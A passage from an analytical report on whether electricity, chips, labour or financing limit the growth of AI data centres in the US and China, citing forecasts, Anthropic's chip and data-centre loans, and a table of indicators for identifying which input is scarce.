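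Sources that agree power is the limit can still disagree about what is scarce. The magazine Works in Progress argues that the US has no energy shortage and that the difficulty is connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid. SemiAnalysis expects a shortage of power plants to be a major bottleneck as well. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) helps to reconcile these views. It projects that if demand is higher than expected, little extra generating capacity will come online by 2030, and existing gas and coal plants will run for more hours. The country can therefore produce more electricity over a year and still have too few plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoons.

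Forecasts of delay are less direct evidence of whether electricity limits AI growth, because a missing customer or late chips can delay a project as easily as a missing grid connection. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that as much as half of that year's planned capacity could be late.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect more than 50 GW of new data centres in 2027 and count 60 GW under construction. They were responding to the investor Brad Gerstner, who had called an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 GW too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. They argue that 40 campuses alone should deliver more than 24 GW in 2027, and that most of these are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. This makes Gerstner's guess look low, but some of the 40 campuses may still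 lack power, since SynMax found a building with all its cooling installed and no sign of electricity.

Goldman Sachs expects a further 52 GW of data centre capacity to come online in the United States in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic expected the whole US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Goldman's forecast for that one year exceeds Anthropic's minimum for the entire sector, although Goldman's figure covers all data centres, not just those used for AI. If these forecasts are roughly right, power limits slow individual projects but do not stop total capacity from growing quickly.

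There is also a risk of building power plants, which last for decades, for data centres that never open or can't pay their bills. But McKinsey's *Powering AI* expects a short-term shortfall and considers building too little the greater near-term risk for power companies. A shortage could last until about 2030, followed by a surplus if demand falls while plants ordered during the shortage are still coming online.

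### Chips, workers and money

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn that the shortage could move from electricity to chips. This is plausible if data centres grow as fast as SemiAnalysis expects. Epoch estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Filling 50 GW of new data centres in 2027 would take more chips in one year, measured by electricity use, than manufacturers had sold in all the years up to 2025.

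Labour is harder to measure. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, describes industry research in which worker shortages, power and local opposition are all constraints, even as construction and investment accelerate. Electricians build data centres, substations and power plants, so a shortage of them would slow all three, and outside observers could easily mistake it for a shortage of power.

The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck on AI growth. It combines Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt with a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of demand by 2030 to suggest a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. It drew on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that have to raise most of their money from outside. But even for the largest companies, Epoch AI expected capital spending to exceed cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, based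 on combined figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests this with Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion:

- Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which benefits from the chip sales, covers part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.
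- Investors lent $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. A company called Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Together, these loans come to as much as $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Huang's estimate. About three-quarters of this is for chips.

Lenders saw more risk in the chip debt that Broadcom doesn't support. They charged 8.5% on that $4.5 billion, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom does support. The unsupported debt is also last in line for repayment, which would itself raise the rate, so Broadcom's support lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is convincing for a fast-growing company backed by Google and Broadcom, but less so for smaller companies or for a year in which investors lose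 confidence. The turbine boom ended in 2001 and 2002 partly because lenders withdrew.

### China, where chips are scarcer

In China, power is easier to get than chips. The country added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar, which produce power only some of the time, made up 83% of it, but China also added 54 GW of coal and gas. Hazy Research describes America as short of power and China as short of chips, because American and allied export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

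Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. To match Colossus 2 with the same chips, Huawei would need about 3.1 GW instead of 1.2 GW. China may well be able to supply the extra power, but Huawei would need 18 times as many chips as Horinger has.

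Huawei can't simply make the AI chips itself, because they need a fast type of memory called HBM, and Huawei has far less of it than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. It expects that gap to shrink to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplied together, these give a gap in total computing output of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly estimates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

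Exporting chips to China would test whether chips are what limits its AI growth. The Council estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. If China received them and put them to use within months, that would suggest chips had been the limit, but if they sat in warehouses waiting for grid connections, power would have become the limit there too.

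### How the limiting input changes the indicators

A power indicator can improve because power became easier to get, or because a shortage of chips or money reduced demand for it. The table shows what other changes would accompany the improvement in each case.

| Change | If power became easier to get | If chips ran short | If money ran short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The load queue shrinks | More sites connect each year | Connected sites draw little power | Developers withdraw and lose deposits |
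| Turbine waits shorten | Shipments rise and new orders stay high | Customers ask for later delivery | Customers cancel or resell turbines |
| Capacity auction prices fall | New power plants win contracts | Utilities lower their demand forecasts | Utilities lower their forecasts, and developers abandon plants |
| Applications for on-site gas plants fall | The grid offers earlier dates | Developers keep permits but delay building | Developers abandon the sites |
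| Fewer finished buildings lack power | Buildings start soon after completion | Buildings have power but few chips | Developers start fewer buildings |

Chip rental prices can help separate these cases. If power became plentiful and chips became the limit, companies would compete for chips, and rents for older ones would rise or at least fall more slowly. If money ran short, companies would buy and rent fewer chips, so rents and turbine orders would probably fall together. Falling rents alone are ambiguous, because rents also fall when better chips arrive.

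In Texas, large users approved by ERCOT drew less than half of their permitted power in June 2026. Either late chips or unfinished buildings could explain this. More grid capacity would not have helped these sites immediately, though it could have helped those still waiting for approval.
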